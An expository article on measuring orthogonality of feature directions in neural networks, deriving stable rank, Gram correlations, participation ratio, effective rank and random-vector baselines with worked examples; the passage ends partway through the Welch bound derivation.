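# Measuring Feature Orthogonality in Neural Representations: Stable Rank, Gram Correlations and Near-Orthogonality Thresholds

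## Features as vectors, and what it means for them to be orthogonal

If a neural network represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of its internal numbers, two features are orthogonal when their directions meet at a right angle. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, care about orthogonality because perpendicular directions should be easier to read and to change separately. They have not agreed on a single measure of it. Papers report a stable rank, an average overlap, an average squared overlap, or the share of pairs whose overlap stays under some cutoff. All of these start from the Gram matrix, a table of pairwise comparisons between the vectors.

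A network processes an input in layers. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons, and each unit produces one number for a given input, called its activation. The activations of a layer with d units form a vector in d-dimensional space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a representation linear if every feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. In an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), a language model reads the word "Canada", and its activation vector might be the sum of vectors for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

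Only the last step, from features to activation vector, has to be linear. The network may need a lot of nonlinear computation to detect, for example, that a word names a country. What should count as a feature is less settled, and Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions without firmly committing to any.

### Three vectors worked by hand

Suppose a layer has two units and three features, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and a third along (3, 4). The inner product, or dot product, of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, so (1, 0) and (3, 4) have inner product 3. The inner product depends on the vectors' lengths as well as the angle between them, and dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle. The lengths here are 1 and 5, so the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, −1 means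 they point in opposite directions, and 0 means they are orthogonal.

Shrinking (3, 4) to length one gives d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and for vectors of length one the inner product and the cosine are the same number. Now place the three vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix D. The Gram matrix G = DᵀD holds the inner product of every column with every other:

| | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
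| d₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| d₃ | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The diagonal entries are squared lengths, and the off-diagonal entries are cosines. Only d₁ and d₂ are orthogonal to each other; d₃ is about 53 degrees from d₁ and 37 degrees from d₂. If all three unit vectors were mutually orthogonal, every off-diagonal entry would be zero.

Cosines describe pairs of vectors, but we can measure how the whole set crowds around a direction in the plane by taking the inner product of each of the three vectors with a unit vector in that direction, then summing the squares. Along d₃ the total is 0.36 + 0.64 + 1 = 2. Perpendicular to d₃, along (−0.8, 0.6), it is 0.64 + 0.36 + 0 = 1. These are the largest and smallest totals for any direction in the plane, and both are eigenvalues of G. The third eigenvalue is 0 because the three vectors span only two dimensions. The singular values of D are the square roots of the nonzero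 eigenvalues, about 1.41 and 1.

The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is 3 here. Overlap between unit vectors doesn't change that total, but it makes the eigenvalues unequal. Three orthogonal unit vectors would have eigenvalues 1, 1 and 1, whereas this set has 2, 1 and 0.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

In d dimensions, at most d nonzero vectors can be mutually orthogonal, because d such vectors already span the space. Three directions in a plane, for example, cannot all be orthogonal to one another. Networks can still represent more than d features if the feature directions overlap, which is called superposition. For a fixed tolerance on this overlap, the number of almost orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with d.

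Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in very small networks trained to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When a network had two dimensions for five features that were nearly always active, it represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it represented more of them. When the five features were equally important and each was present on 5 percent of inputs, their directions formed a regular pentagon.

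Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have cosine 0.31, and all other pairs have cosine −0.81. Suppose the network reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the five readings going round the pentagon are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The four unwanted readings are interference. The small networks passed their readings through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so removes the two readings of −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 before the ReLU removes the other two, and slightly longer feature vectors can make up for the resulting drop in the first reading.

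This works because features are rarely active together. When two features that are not neighbours are both active, the readout is only 0.19 for each of them, but 0.62 for the inactive feature between them.

Researchers don't know a real network's features in advance, so they train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find candidates. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero number by a corresponding direction and adds the results to rebuild the original vector. Researchers train the SAE to rebuild the vector accurately from few nonzero numbers. The decoder's directions form the columns of a matrix called the dictionary, which corresponds to D in the example above.

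These dictionaries are usually overcomplete, meaning they have more columns than dimensions. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses five columns per dimension, which for the vision model DINOv2 means 3,840 directions in a 768-dimensional space. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) uses 65,536 features in a language model, with only 20 active at a time. The columns of an overcomplete dictionary cannot all be exactly orthogonal, so the practical question is which columns overlap and by how much.

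A dictionary is also only an estimate. Fel and colleagues trained SAEs on DINOv2 that differed only in their random initialization. For one common type of SAE, when they matched the columns of two dictionaries as closely as possible, the average cosine between matched columns was only about 0.5. The angles measured between decoder columns therefore describe a particular SAE and may not describe the underlying network.

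### Directions and activation patterns are different objects

So far the vectors have been directions in activation space. Many papers instead start from a matrix X with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of k units, so that each column records how strongly one unit responded to each input. These columns also have a Gram matrix, but its entries compare when units are active and don't measure the directions of features.

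The two kinds of measurement often share a name. Fel and colleagues compute stable rank on the dictionary and treat a low value as desirable because it is a sign of structure among the concepts. Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, compute stable rank on a layer's activations during training. There, a value that stays near 1 helps identify a network whose responses have collapsed onto a single direction. Fewer than 1 percent of their collapsed runs reached a training loss below 0.001.

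Averages of pairwise overlap have the same ambiguity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average the absolute cosines between decoder columns, while *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) averages the absolute correlations between the activation profiles of hidden neurons.

Neither kind of overlap constrains the other. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove this with two short constructions, which look like this with four inputs:

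| | Directions | Strengths on the four inputs | Cosine of directions | Cosine of activation patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different directions, same timing | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1, 0, 2, 3 and 1, 0, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Same direction, different timing | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1, 2, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 3, 4 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, two perpendicular features always fire together at equal strength. In the bottom row, one feature covers the weak responses along a direction and the other covers the strong ones, so they never fire together. The features reconstruct the activation vectors perfectly in both cases, so a good reconstruction does not rule out either. The last column uses raw activations, without subtracting each unit's mean.

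Perpendicular features can also fire together in ordinary cases. "Country" and "North America" would both be active on "Canada", whatever the angle between them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a test bed with five exactly orthogonal directions in 20 dimensions, where one feature tended to fire along with each of the other four.

Many papers look only at directions, partly because it is convenient. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that researchers can compute decoder cosines from the SAE's weights alone, without running the model on any data. But these cosines cannot show whether two features are ever active on the same tokens, the words or word pieces that a language model reads.

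*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) proposes a quantity that uses both objects. The effective interference between two features with unit-length directions is their cosine, times the fraction of inputs on which both are active, times the average product of their strengths on those inputs. This can rank pairs in the opposite order from cosine alone. For example, a pair with cosine 0.8 scores zero if the two features are never active together, while a pair with cosine 0.1 scores 0.1 if both features are active on half of all inputs, with an average product of 2.

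The two objects are logically independent, but training can link them. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues studied, features that tended to occur together ended up orthogonal if there was room, and otherwise pointed in similar directions. Mutually exclusive features often ended up pointing in opposite directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) adds that overlap can improve reconstruction when a few shared patterns account for most of the variation in the features. Each feature then helps reconstruct the others in proportion to the variance they share. A nonzero cosine may therefore reflect a real relationship in the data, not just a shortage of space.

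### Disentanglement, and the hope attached to orthogonality

A representation is disentangled when it separates the underlying factors that vary in the data, such as an object's colour and size. In the weaker of the term's two senses, each factor needs a separate direction. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, require these directions to be approximately orthogonal, but not to line up with individual units.

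Disentanglement in the strict sense requires one coordinate per factor. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) uses "complete disentanglement" only for a one-to-one match between the learned coordinates and the true ones. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proposes a formal definition that allows a factor more than one coordinate. It splits the space into parts, which may each span several dimensions, and requires that a change in one factor act only on that factor's part.

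If colour lies along (1, 0) and size along (0, 1), each unit tracks one factor, and the representation is disentangled in the strict sense. A 45-degree rotation moves colour to (0.71, 0.71) and size to (−0.71, 0.71). The directions are still orthogonal, but each unit now responds to both factors, so the representation is disentangled only in the weak sense. Rotation does not change the Gram matrix of the directions, as Elhage and colleagues note for their own networks, so no number computed from that matrix can distinguish the weak sense from the strict one.

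Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Representation Learning Through Latent Canonicalizations* (2020) cites work that found little connection between strict disentanglement and success on later tasks, and its own method does not require alignment with coordinates.

The case for orthogonality as a sign of the weak sense rests on a short calculation set out by Miller and colleagues. If the feature strengths are z, the activation vector is Dz. Reading every feature with a dot product gives DᵀDz, which is Gz. When the columns of D are orthogonal and have length one, G is the identity matrix and the readings equal the true strengths. Otherwise, each reading picks up a share of every active feature that overlaps with the one being read. In the three-vector example, if d₁ and d₂ are present at strength 1 and d₃ is absent, the readings are 1, 1 and 1.4, so the absent feature gives the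 strongest reading. Interventions spill over in the same way, so raising the strength of the first feature raises the reading of the third by 0.6 times as much.

Being able to read a feature with little interference from others should also help a system generalise. Vafidis and colleagues give the example of someone learning to judge whether bananas are ripe. If ripeness has its own direction, with little interference from other attributes, a simple readout trained on bananas should work on mangos without further training.

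Features can be separated without being orthogonal. For example, d₂ and d₃ have a cosine of 0.8, but the vector (1.67, 0) has dot product 1 with d₃ and 0 with d₂, so it reads d₃ without interference from d₂. Because this vector is longer than d₃, it amplifies noise more than d₃ would. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) distinguishes functions that become separable after a rotation from functions that need a more general linear transformation, in which the directions may overlap, as they do here. In an overcomplete dictionary, this method cannot remove interference for all features at once, because the columns outnumber the dimensions.

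Researchers have used low cosines as a quick check that features are distinct. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes trying this on categories of reasoning steps found with an SAE, using the average and the largest absolute cosine between decoder directions. The cosines were close to 1 under every SAE configuration, so they were nearly useless for choosing between sets of categories, and the researchers switched to a measure based on what the categories meant.

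## The four metrics and the algebra that connects them

A dictionary with 3,840 columns contains about 7.4 million distinct pairs of features, each with its own cosine. Each metric summarizes these cosines as a single number. Stable rank uses the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix G. The mean and squared Gram correlations are averages over G's off-diagonal entries, and the near-orthogonal fraction is the fraction of those entries that are small. Fairly simple algebra connects the metrics, so knowing one often limits the possible values of another.

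The formulas below assume that all k feature columns have length one, so G has ones on its diagonal and cosines everywhere else. They apply to both feature directions (the columns of D) and activation patterns (the columns of X). If we subtract each unit's mean over the inputs from its column of X before scaling the column to length one, the cosines are ordinary correlation coefficients.

The table shows every metric for the three vectors from the previous section: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Their cosines are 0, 0.6 and 0.8, and the eigenvalues of their Gram matrix are 2, 1 and 0.

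| Metric | Definition for unit columns | Three vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | k divided by the largest eigenvalue of G | 1.5 |
| Mean Gram correlation, signed | average cosine | 0.47 |
| Mean Gram correlation, absolute | average absolute cosine | 0.47 |
| Squared Gram correlation, q | average squared cosine | 0.33 |
| Near-orthogonal fraction, ε = 0.1 | share of pairs with absolute cosine at most ε | 1 pair in 3 |
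| Coherence | largest absolute cosine | 0.8 |
| Mean maximum cosine | each feature's largest absolute cosine, averaged over features | 0.73 |
| Participation ratio | k² divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues of G | 1.8 |
| Effective rank of G | exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues | 1.89 |

### Stable rank

The stable rank of D is its squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared largest singular value. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squares of all the entries of D, which is k when every column has length one. The squared largest singular value is the largest eigenvalue of G, written λmax. Therefore

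stable rank = k / λmax.

λmax is the largest total of squared cosines that the features reach along any direction. Dividing λmax by k gives the average squared cosine between the features and that direction, and the stable rank is one over this average. The stable rank does not depend on how the features spread over the other directions. For the three vectors in the earlier worked example, the total of 2 along (0.6, 0.8) gives an average of 2/3 and a stable rank of 1.5.

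The stable rank is always between 1 and the ordinary rank (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024, *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*). It is 1 when all the features lie on one line, and it equals the ordinary rank when all the nonzero singular values are the same, which can happen without orthogonal features. For example, adding (−0.8, 0.6) to the three vectors brings the stable rank to 2, the maximum in a plane, even though four of the six pairs have cosines of 0.6 or 0.8 in absolute value. A high stable rank in an overcomplete dictionary therefore means that no direction is especially crowded, but the features may still be far from perpendicular.

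Removing a feature can also raise the stable rank, although it can never raise the ordinary rank. Removing (0.6, 0.8) from the three vectors leaves two perpendicular ones, and the stable rank goes from 1.5 to 2. Ipsen and Saibaba give a similar example in which the removed column is longer than the others.

Stable rank comes from numerical linear algebra. In *Sampling from large matrices*, Rudelson and Vershynin (2008) wanted to approximate a matrix too large for a computer's working memory by reading only a random selection of its rows, favoring rows with larger norms. They proved that the number of rows needed grows roughly as r log r, where r is the stable rank, which they called the "numerical rank", and does not depend separately on the matrix's dimensions. The best previous result required a number of rows that grew as r².

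They preferred this quantity to ordinary rank because a tiny change in a matrix can change its rank but barely affects r. Ipsen and Saibaba give the example of a matrix whose singular values are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. With 100 such values, its rank is 100 but its stable rank is below 4/3, because the matrix acts strongly in only a few directions.

A low stable rank helped Rudelson and Vershynin because it meant reading fewer rows. Ipsen and Saibaba cite work in which lowering the stable rank of a network's weight matrices can reduce its errors on new data, and work on recommender systems in which a higher stable rank goes with better performance. The formula alone does not determine whether a high or low value is better for a set of features.

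### Mean Gram correlation, signed and absolute

The signed mean, m, is the average of the off-diagonal entries of G. We can get it without looking at any individual pair. Let s be the sum of all k feature vectors. The squared length of s is the inner product of s with itself, and multiplying that out gives every entry of G once. The diagonal contributes k and the off-diagonal entries contribute k(k − 1)m, so

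m = (‖s‖² − k) / (k(k − 1)).

For the three vectors, s is (1.6, 1.8) and its squared length is 5.8. Subtracting 3 and dividing by 6 gives 0.47.

In this formula, m depends only on the length of the sum. If the features share a common direction, their sum is long and m is large. In a big dictionary, m is almost exactly the squared length of the average feature vector. If the features cancel out, m is zero or slightly negative, however much individual pairs overlap. The five vectors of the pentagon in the previous section add up to zero, so their signed mean is −0.25, even though no pair is close to orthogonal and the average absolute cosine is 0.56. Because ‖s‖² can't be negative, m can never go below −1/(k − 1), which is practically zero for thousands of features.

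The signed mean also depends on the sign of each vector. Replacing (0.6, 0.8) with (−0.6, −0.8) changes m from 0.47 to −0.47 and leaves every other number in the table unchanged. The sign is meaningful for activation patterns and for the decoder of an SAE with nonnegative strengths, but m is partly arbitrary when a method such as principal component analysis determines directions only up to sign.

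A large positive m implies a low stable rank. The largest eigenvalue of G is at least ‖s‖²/k, which equals 1 + (k − 1)m, so the stable rank is at most k / (1 + (k − 1)m). When m is positive, this limit is below 1/m. For example, a signed mean of 0.05 keeps the stable rank under 20 regardless of the number of features or dimensions. A low stable rank does not imply a large positive m, because features can lie near a single line with half of them pointing each way.

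Taking absolute values before averaging prevents positive and negative values from cancelling, so the absolute mean is zero only when all pairs are orthogonal. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) uses a similar measure, averaging the absolute covariances between units in a network's second-to-last layer. Covariances are not divided by the units' standard deviations, so this average also rises when the units vary more. The shortcut through s does not work for absolute values.

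### Squared Gram correlation

Squaring is another way to stop positive and negative cosines from cancelling. The squared Frobenius norm of G adds up the squares of all its entries. The diagonal again contributes k, and the rest contribute k(k − 1) times the average squared cosine, so

q = (‖G‖²_F − k) / (k(k − 1)).

For the three vectors, the squared entries of G add up to 5, which gives q = 2/6. Since q is an average of squares, its square root, here 0.58, is easier to compare with the other averages.

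Squaring gives more weight to large overlaps. One pair with a cosine of 0.8 adds as much to q as 64 pairs with a cosine of 0.1, but only as much to the absolute mean as eight such pairs. Also, q equals m² plus the variance of the cosines, so q and m² are nearly equal only if all pairs have about the same cosine, including its sign. A set of features with m = 0 can still have a large q.

Squared cosines matter in practice because they measure how much changing one feature disturbs the others. Raising one feature's strength by δ changes every other feature's reading by δ times the cosine between the two. The squares of these unwanted changes add up to δ²(k − 1)q, averaged over the choice of which feature to raise. In the three-vector example, that is two thirds of δ².

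Miller and colleagues, who call q the mean self-coherence, extend this to a network's output. In a simplified model of how features produce outputs, they compare the output after an intervention with the output that a perfectly isolated change would have produced. If K randomly chosen features are active, with independent strengths that have mean zero and variance σ², the average squared difference is at most a constant times (k − 1)q(Kσ² + δ²), and it may be much smaller. Because of the factor k − 1, the same q allows more total interference in a larger dictionary, which matters when comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

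### Near-orthogonal fraction and the worst cases

The near-orthogonal fraction is the share of distinct pairs whose absolute cosine is at most a threshold ε. A threshold of 0.1 accepts angles between about 84 and 96 degrees, and only one of the three pairs in the example passes.

The fraction depends only on how many pairs fail, so a pair with cosine 0.11 counts as much as two identical features. If the cosines of 0.6 and 0.8 in the example both fell to 0.2, which would take a third dimension, the fraction would stay at one in three while q dropped from 0.33 to 0.03. Reporting the fraction at several thresholds helps because the values show the distribution of absolute cosines. Even the full distribution leaves out the signs and doesn't show whether the overlapping pairs all involve the same few features.

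A small q guarantees a large near-orthogonal fraction. Each pair that fails the threshold ε adds more than ε² to the sum of squared cosines, so the share of failing pairs is at most q/ε². If q is 0.001, at least 90 percent of pairs pass a threshold of 0.1. A large near-orthogonal fraction tells us less about q. If 99 percent of pairs pass that same threshold, q can still be anywhere between 0.0001 and 0.02, depending on the sizes of the passing and failing cosines.

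Two further numbers describe the pairs that overlap most. The first, coherence, is the largest absolute cosine between any two features in the dictionary. A single duplicated feature raises it to 1, however large the dictionary. Fel and colleagues report coherence for their SAEs and connect it to compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, where low coherence makes recovery easier.

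The mean maximum cosine is the average, over features, of each feature's largest absolute cosine with any other feature. It measures how close a typical feature is to its nearest neighbour, up to sign, and is less sensitive than the coherence to one pair with a large cosine. In the three-vector example, the largest values are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, so the mean is 0.73. The metric is at least the absolute mean and at most the coherence.

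Low coherence limits the overlap between every pair of features, but it gives only a weak guarantee about the set as a whole, because many small overlaps can add up if the features share a common direction. The largest eigenvalue of G is at most 1 + (k − 1)μ, where μ is the coherence, so the stable rank is at least k / (1 + (k − 1)μ). For 3,840 features with a coherence of 0.1, this guarantees a stable rank of only about 10.

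### How the participation ratio connects pairs to eigenvalues

The participation ratio connects q, which is an average over pairs, to stable rank, which is a property of the eigenvalues. It is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues of G, divided by the sum of their squares. If r eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it equals r. When the eigenvalues are unequal, it is a fractional count that gives more weight to the larger ones. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) calls it a "softer count of eigenvalues" and describes it as a popular measure of dimensionality.

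For unit columns the eigenvalues add up to k. Their squares add up to ‖G‖²_F, which the formula for q shows to be k + k(k − 1)q. Dividing k² by this gives

participation ratio = k / (1 + (k − 1)q).

For the three vectors, this is 3 / (1 + 2/3) = 1.8, the same as (2 + 1)² / (4 + 1). *ERank in Latent Space as an Image-Complexity and Richness Measure* (Smirnov, Kononov and colleagues, 2026) proves the identity for correlations between the channels of an image network.

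The identity means that q and the participation ratio carry the same information once k is known, so a paper that reports both has made only one measurement. For a fixed k, the same q always gives the same participation ratio, however the overlap is arranged. When (k − 1)q is much larger than 1, the participation ratio is close to 1/q, so an average squared cosine of 0.01 corresponds to roughly 100 effective dimensions.

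Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera had found a special case earlier, while studying how the dimensionality of activity in the taste cortex of rats grows with the number of neurons recorded (*Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity*, 2015). If the neurons have equal variance and every pair has the same correlation ρ, then q is ρ², and the participation ratio cannot exceed 1/ρ² however many neurons are recorded. If the neurons instead form Q equal clusters, with correlation ρ inside each cluster and none between clusters, the limit rises to Q/ρ². This follows from the identity because in a large population only about one pair in Q belongs to the same cluster, so q is about ρ²/Q.

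Stable rank and the participation ratio both count directions in effective use, and two short steps show how far apart they can be:

- Every eigenvalue is at most λmax, so the sum of the squared eigenvalues is at most λmax times their sum, or kλmax. Hence the participation ratio is at least k/λmax, which is the stable rank.
- The sum of the squared eigenvalues is at least λmax², since that is one of its terms. Hence the participation ratio is at most k²/λmax², which is the stable rank squared.

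Together, for unit columns,

stable rank ≤ participation ratio ≤ (stable rank)².

In the three-vector example these are 1.5, 1.8 and 2.25. The first two are equal when the nonzero eigenvalues are all equal. The last two are close when one eigenvalue is far larger than each of many others. For example, if 1,000 features all have a cosine of 0.1 with one another, the largest eigenvalue is 100.9 and the rest are 0.9. The stable rank is then 9.9, and the participation ratio is 91, close to its upper limit of 98.

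We can use these limits to bound q for papers that report only stable rank. Fel and colleagues trained a 2,000-column dictionary whose columns had to stay close to weighted averages of real activation vectors, and measured a stable rank of 5.89. Their formula for coherence assumes unit-length columns. If they also computed the stable rank on unit-length columns, the participation ratio must be between 5.9 and 34.7, and q between about 0.03 and 0.17. The root-mean-square cosine is then at least 0.17, so this dictionary cannot be close to orthogonal on average.

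It is easy to compute stable rank incorrectly by applying the formula to G instead of D. In the example, the stable rank of D is 1.5, whereas the squared Frobenius norm of G divided by the square of its largest eigenvalue is 5/4. Ipsen and Saibaba prove that the value for G never exceeds the value for D. The value for G equals the squared stable rank of D divided by the participation ratio.

### Effective rank

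A third way to count directions uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is divided. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a replacement for ordinary rank in signal-processing problems where the aim is to make a matrix's rank as small as possible. Ordinary rank jumps between whole numbers, so numerical methods that improve a solution in small steps can't work with it. Their effective rank takes the singular values of a matrix, divides them by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and computes

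effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

If the singular values are equal, this is the ordinary rank. If one of them dominates, it is close to 1.

Applied to G, whose singular values are its eigenvalues, effective rank belongs to the same family as the other two counts. Smirnov and colleagues write the family as (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1 − α)), where the pᵢ are now the shares of the eigenvalues and α sets how much the large shares dominate. Setting α = 2 gives the participation ratio. As α approaches 1 the formula approaches effective rank, and as α grows without limit it approaches 1 divided by the largest share, which is the stable rank of D. The result never increases as α increases, so

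stable rank ≤ participation ratio ≤ effective rank of G ≤ ordinary rank.

An example from Roy and Vetterli shows how wide the gaps can be even for a tiny matrix. They arrange four variables in a ring, with correlation ρ between neighbours and ρ² between opposites. With ρ = 0.5, the eigenvalues are 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. The stable rank is 1.78, the participation ratio 2.56, the effective rank 3.08 and the ordinary rank 4. All four are reasonable measures of how many dimensions the variables occupy.

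The differences come mainly from the small eigenvalues. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that the participation ratio emphasises components with substantial energy, while the entropy-based count is more sensitive to a long tail of weak ones. It uses such counts to distinguish a truly low-dimensional spectrum from one with a single large component and a long tail.

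*Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020), a tutorial for psychologists, recommends the entropy-based count (effective rank) for general use and the participation ratio as a more conservative estimate. It advises against the count based on the largest eigenvalue, which is equivalent to stable rank, and illustrates the problem with four variables. Eigenvalues of 2, 2, 0 and 0 give 2 on all three measures. Changing them to 2, 1, 1 and 0 raises the participation ratio to 2.67 and the effective rank to 2.83, but the stable rank remains at 2. This is a good reason not to use stable rank to summarise a dataset's dimensionality. It is less of a problem for checking whether many features share one direction, because the largest eigenvalue measures that.

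Papers also differ in which matrix they use for effective rank. Fel and colleagues use the singular values of the dictionary D, as Roy and Vetterli's definition implies, whereas Smirnov and colleagues use the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. The eigenvalues of G are the squares of the singular values of D, and squaring makes them less equal, so the effective rank from G is never higher than the one from D. For the three vectors, it is 1.89 from G and 1.97 from D. The gap can be much larger for a spectrum with a long tail. The dictionary with a stable rank of 5.89 had an effective rank of 310 by the singular-value definition, which is compatible with a participation ratio of at most 34.7.

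### Computing the metrics

Forming G directly takes a lot of memory and computation when k is large. The 65,536-feature dictionary that Miller and colleagues use has a Gram matrix with 4.3 billion entries, which take up about 17 gigabytes at four bytes each. The number of operations is proportional to k²d, because each of the k² entries is an inner product of two d-dimensional vectors.

The signed mean needs none of this. Adding up the columns takes about kd additions, and the squared length of the sum gives m.

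We can compute q from DDᵀ, a d × d matrix, instead of G = DᵀD, because the two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues and therefore the same Frobenius norm. For the three vectors, DDᵀ has 1.36 and 1.64 on the diagonal and 0.48 in both off-diagonal positions. The squares of its four entries add up to 5, the same total as for G. If the 65,536 features were in a space of 2,048 dimensions, DDᵀ would have 4.2 million entries and take up about 17 megabytes, and the arithmetic would fall by a factor of k/d = 32. For activation patterns, where each column has one entry per input, the number of inputs n replaces d, and G may well be the smaller matrix.

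The participation ratio can then be computed from q without any eigenvalues, as *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) points out for covariance matrices. Stable rank requires only the largest eigenvalue. Power iteration, a standard way to find it, multiplies a random vector by D and then by Dᵀ, rescales it, and repeats until its length before rescaling stabilizes. Each round takes about 2kd multiplications. Effective rank takes the most computation of the spectral measures because it requires all the nonzero eigenvalues, though these can also be computed from DDᵀ.

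The absolute mean, the near-orthogonal fraction, coherence and the mean maximum cosine have no such shortcut, because taking absolute values, counting and finding a maximum all require the individual cosines. A program can avoid storing all of G by computing it one block of columns at a time and keeping only running totals and maxima.

Sampling reduces the arithmetic as well. At each training step, Miller and colleagues computed their penalty on squared overlaps from 1,024 randomly drawn features, which gives about 524,000 pairs instead of 2.1 billion. A random sample gives unbiased estimates of q, the two means and the near-orthogonal fraction. It is unsuitable for measuring coherence, because the chance that it contains both members of the single worst pair is about 1 in 4,100. Estimating the mean maximum cosine requires comparing the sampled features with the full dictionary, because a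 feature's nearest neighbour is usually outside the sample.

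## What values to expect from orthogonal, random and optimally packed vectors

To interpret an orthogonality score, we need to know the metric's value for random vectors and for the best possible arrangement. In 768 dimensions, for example, 99.4 percent of pairs of random directions have an absolute cosine of at most 0.1. A dictionary in which 99 percent of feature pairs meet this threshold therefore does slightly worse than one with random starting values and no training.

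The main example in this section has k = 16,384 unit-length features in d = 768 dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses these sizes for a set of artificial features for testing SAEs. The table gives the reference values, and the rest of the section derives them.

| Metric | Orthonormal set (k ≤ 768) | 16,384 random vectors | 16,384 vectors in a tight frame |
|---|---|---|---|
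| Squared Gram correlation, q | 0 | 0.00130 | 0.00124, the minimum |
| Mean absolute cosine | 0 | 0.029 | at most 0.035 |
| Share of pairs above 0.1 | 0 | 0.56% | depends on the frame |
| Stable rank | k | 519 | 768, the maximum |
| Participation ratio | k | 734 | 768, the maximum |
| Mean maximum cosine | 0 | 0.15 | at least 0.035 |
| Coherence | 0 | 0.21 | at least 0.035 |

The first column lists the ideal values, which come from an orthonormal set, whose vectors are mutually orthogonal and have length one. No overcomplete dictionary can reach these values, so they are a poor standard for SAEs.

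### Random directions

Suppose we draw unit vectors independently, with every direction equally likely. For any two of them, we can choose the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis, which makes their cosine the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so the average squared cosine is 1/d. This gives q ≈ 1/d for any number of vectors. In 768 dimensions, 1/d is 0.00130, and a typical cosine has a size of about 1/√768 = 0.036, which corresponds to an angle about two degrees from a right angle.

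The other averages require the whole distribution of cosines. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the exact density of the angle θ between two random vectors, which is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). They prove that as d grows, the angles' deviations from 90 degrees approach a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√d. The fit is already close in five dimensions. For small deviations the cosine is nearly equal to the deviation in radians, so the cosines are approximately normal too. This leads to two more reference values:

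- The mean absolute cosine is √(2/(πd)), because the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. For d = 768 this is 0.029.
- The share of pairs with an absolute cosine above ε is the probability that a normal variable lands more than ε√d standard deviations from its mean. For ε = 0.1 and d = 768, that is 2.77 standard deviations, and the probability is 0.56 percent. The 16,384 vectors form 134 million pairs, so about 750,000 pairs exceed the threshold.

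For random directions, the signed mean is zero on average. With 134 million pairs its standard deviation is only about 0.000003, so a signed mean of 0.001 would be hundreds of standard deviations from zero, even though it looks negligible.

Stable rank depends on the largest singular value. For a large d × k matrix of independent random entries with mean zero and variance one, most singular values lie between √k − √d and √k + √d when k exceeds d, as *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (2010) explains, and the largest is close to the upper end. The columns of such a matrix have length about √d. Dividing by √d gives columns of length about one and a largest singular value of about 1 + √(k/d). The entries within a unit column are not quite independent, but *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) has versions of the result that require only independent columns.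 Therefore

stable rank ≈ k / (1 + √(k/d))².

In the main example, λmax is about 31.6 and the stable rank is about 519. When there are as many random vectors as dimensions, the formula gives a stable rank of d/4. For d = 768, that is 192, compared with 768 for an orthonormal set. A stable rank far below d therefore does not by itself show that features share a direction.

### The lowest possible overlap

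The Welch bound gives the minimum overlap for an overcomplete dictionary. L. R. Welch published it in 1974 for designing communication signals with low correlations. Datta, Howard and Cochran (2009), in *Geometry of the Welch Bounds*, derive it from the Gram matrix in a few lines:

- G has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, because the columns of D span at most d dimensions. For unit columns the eigenvalues add up to k.
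- The sum of the squares of d numbers with a fixed total is smallest when they are all equal. Here each would be k/d, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least k²/d.
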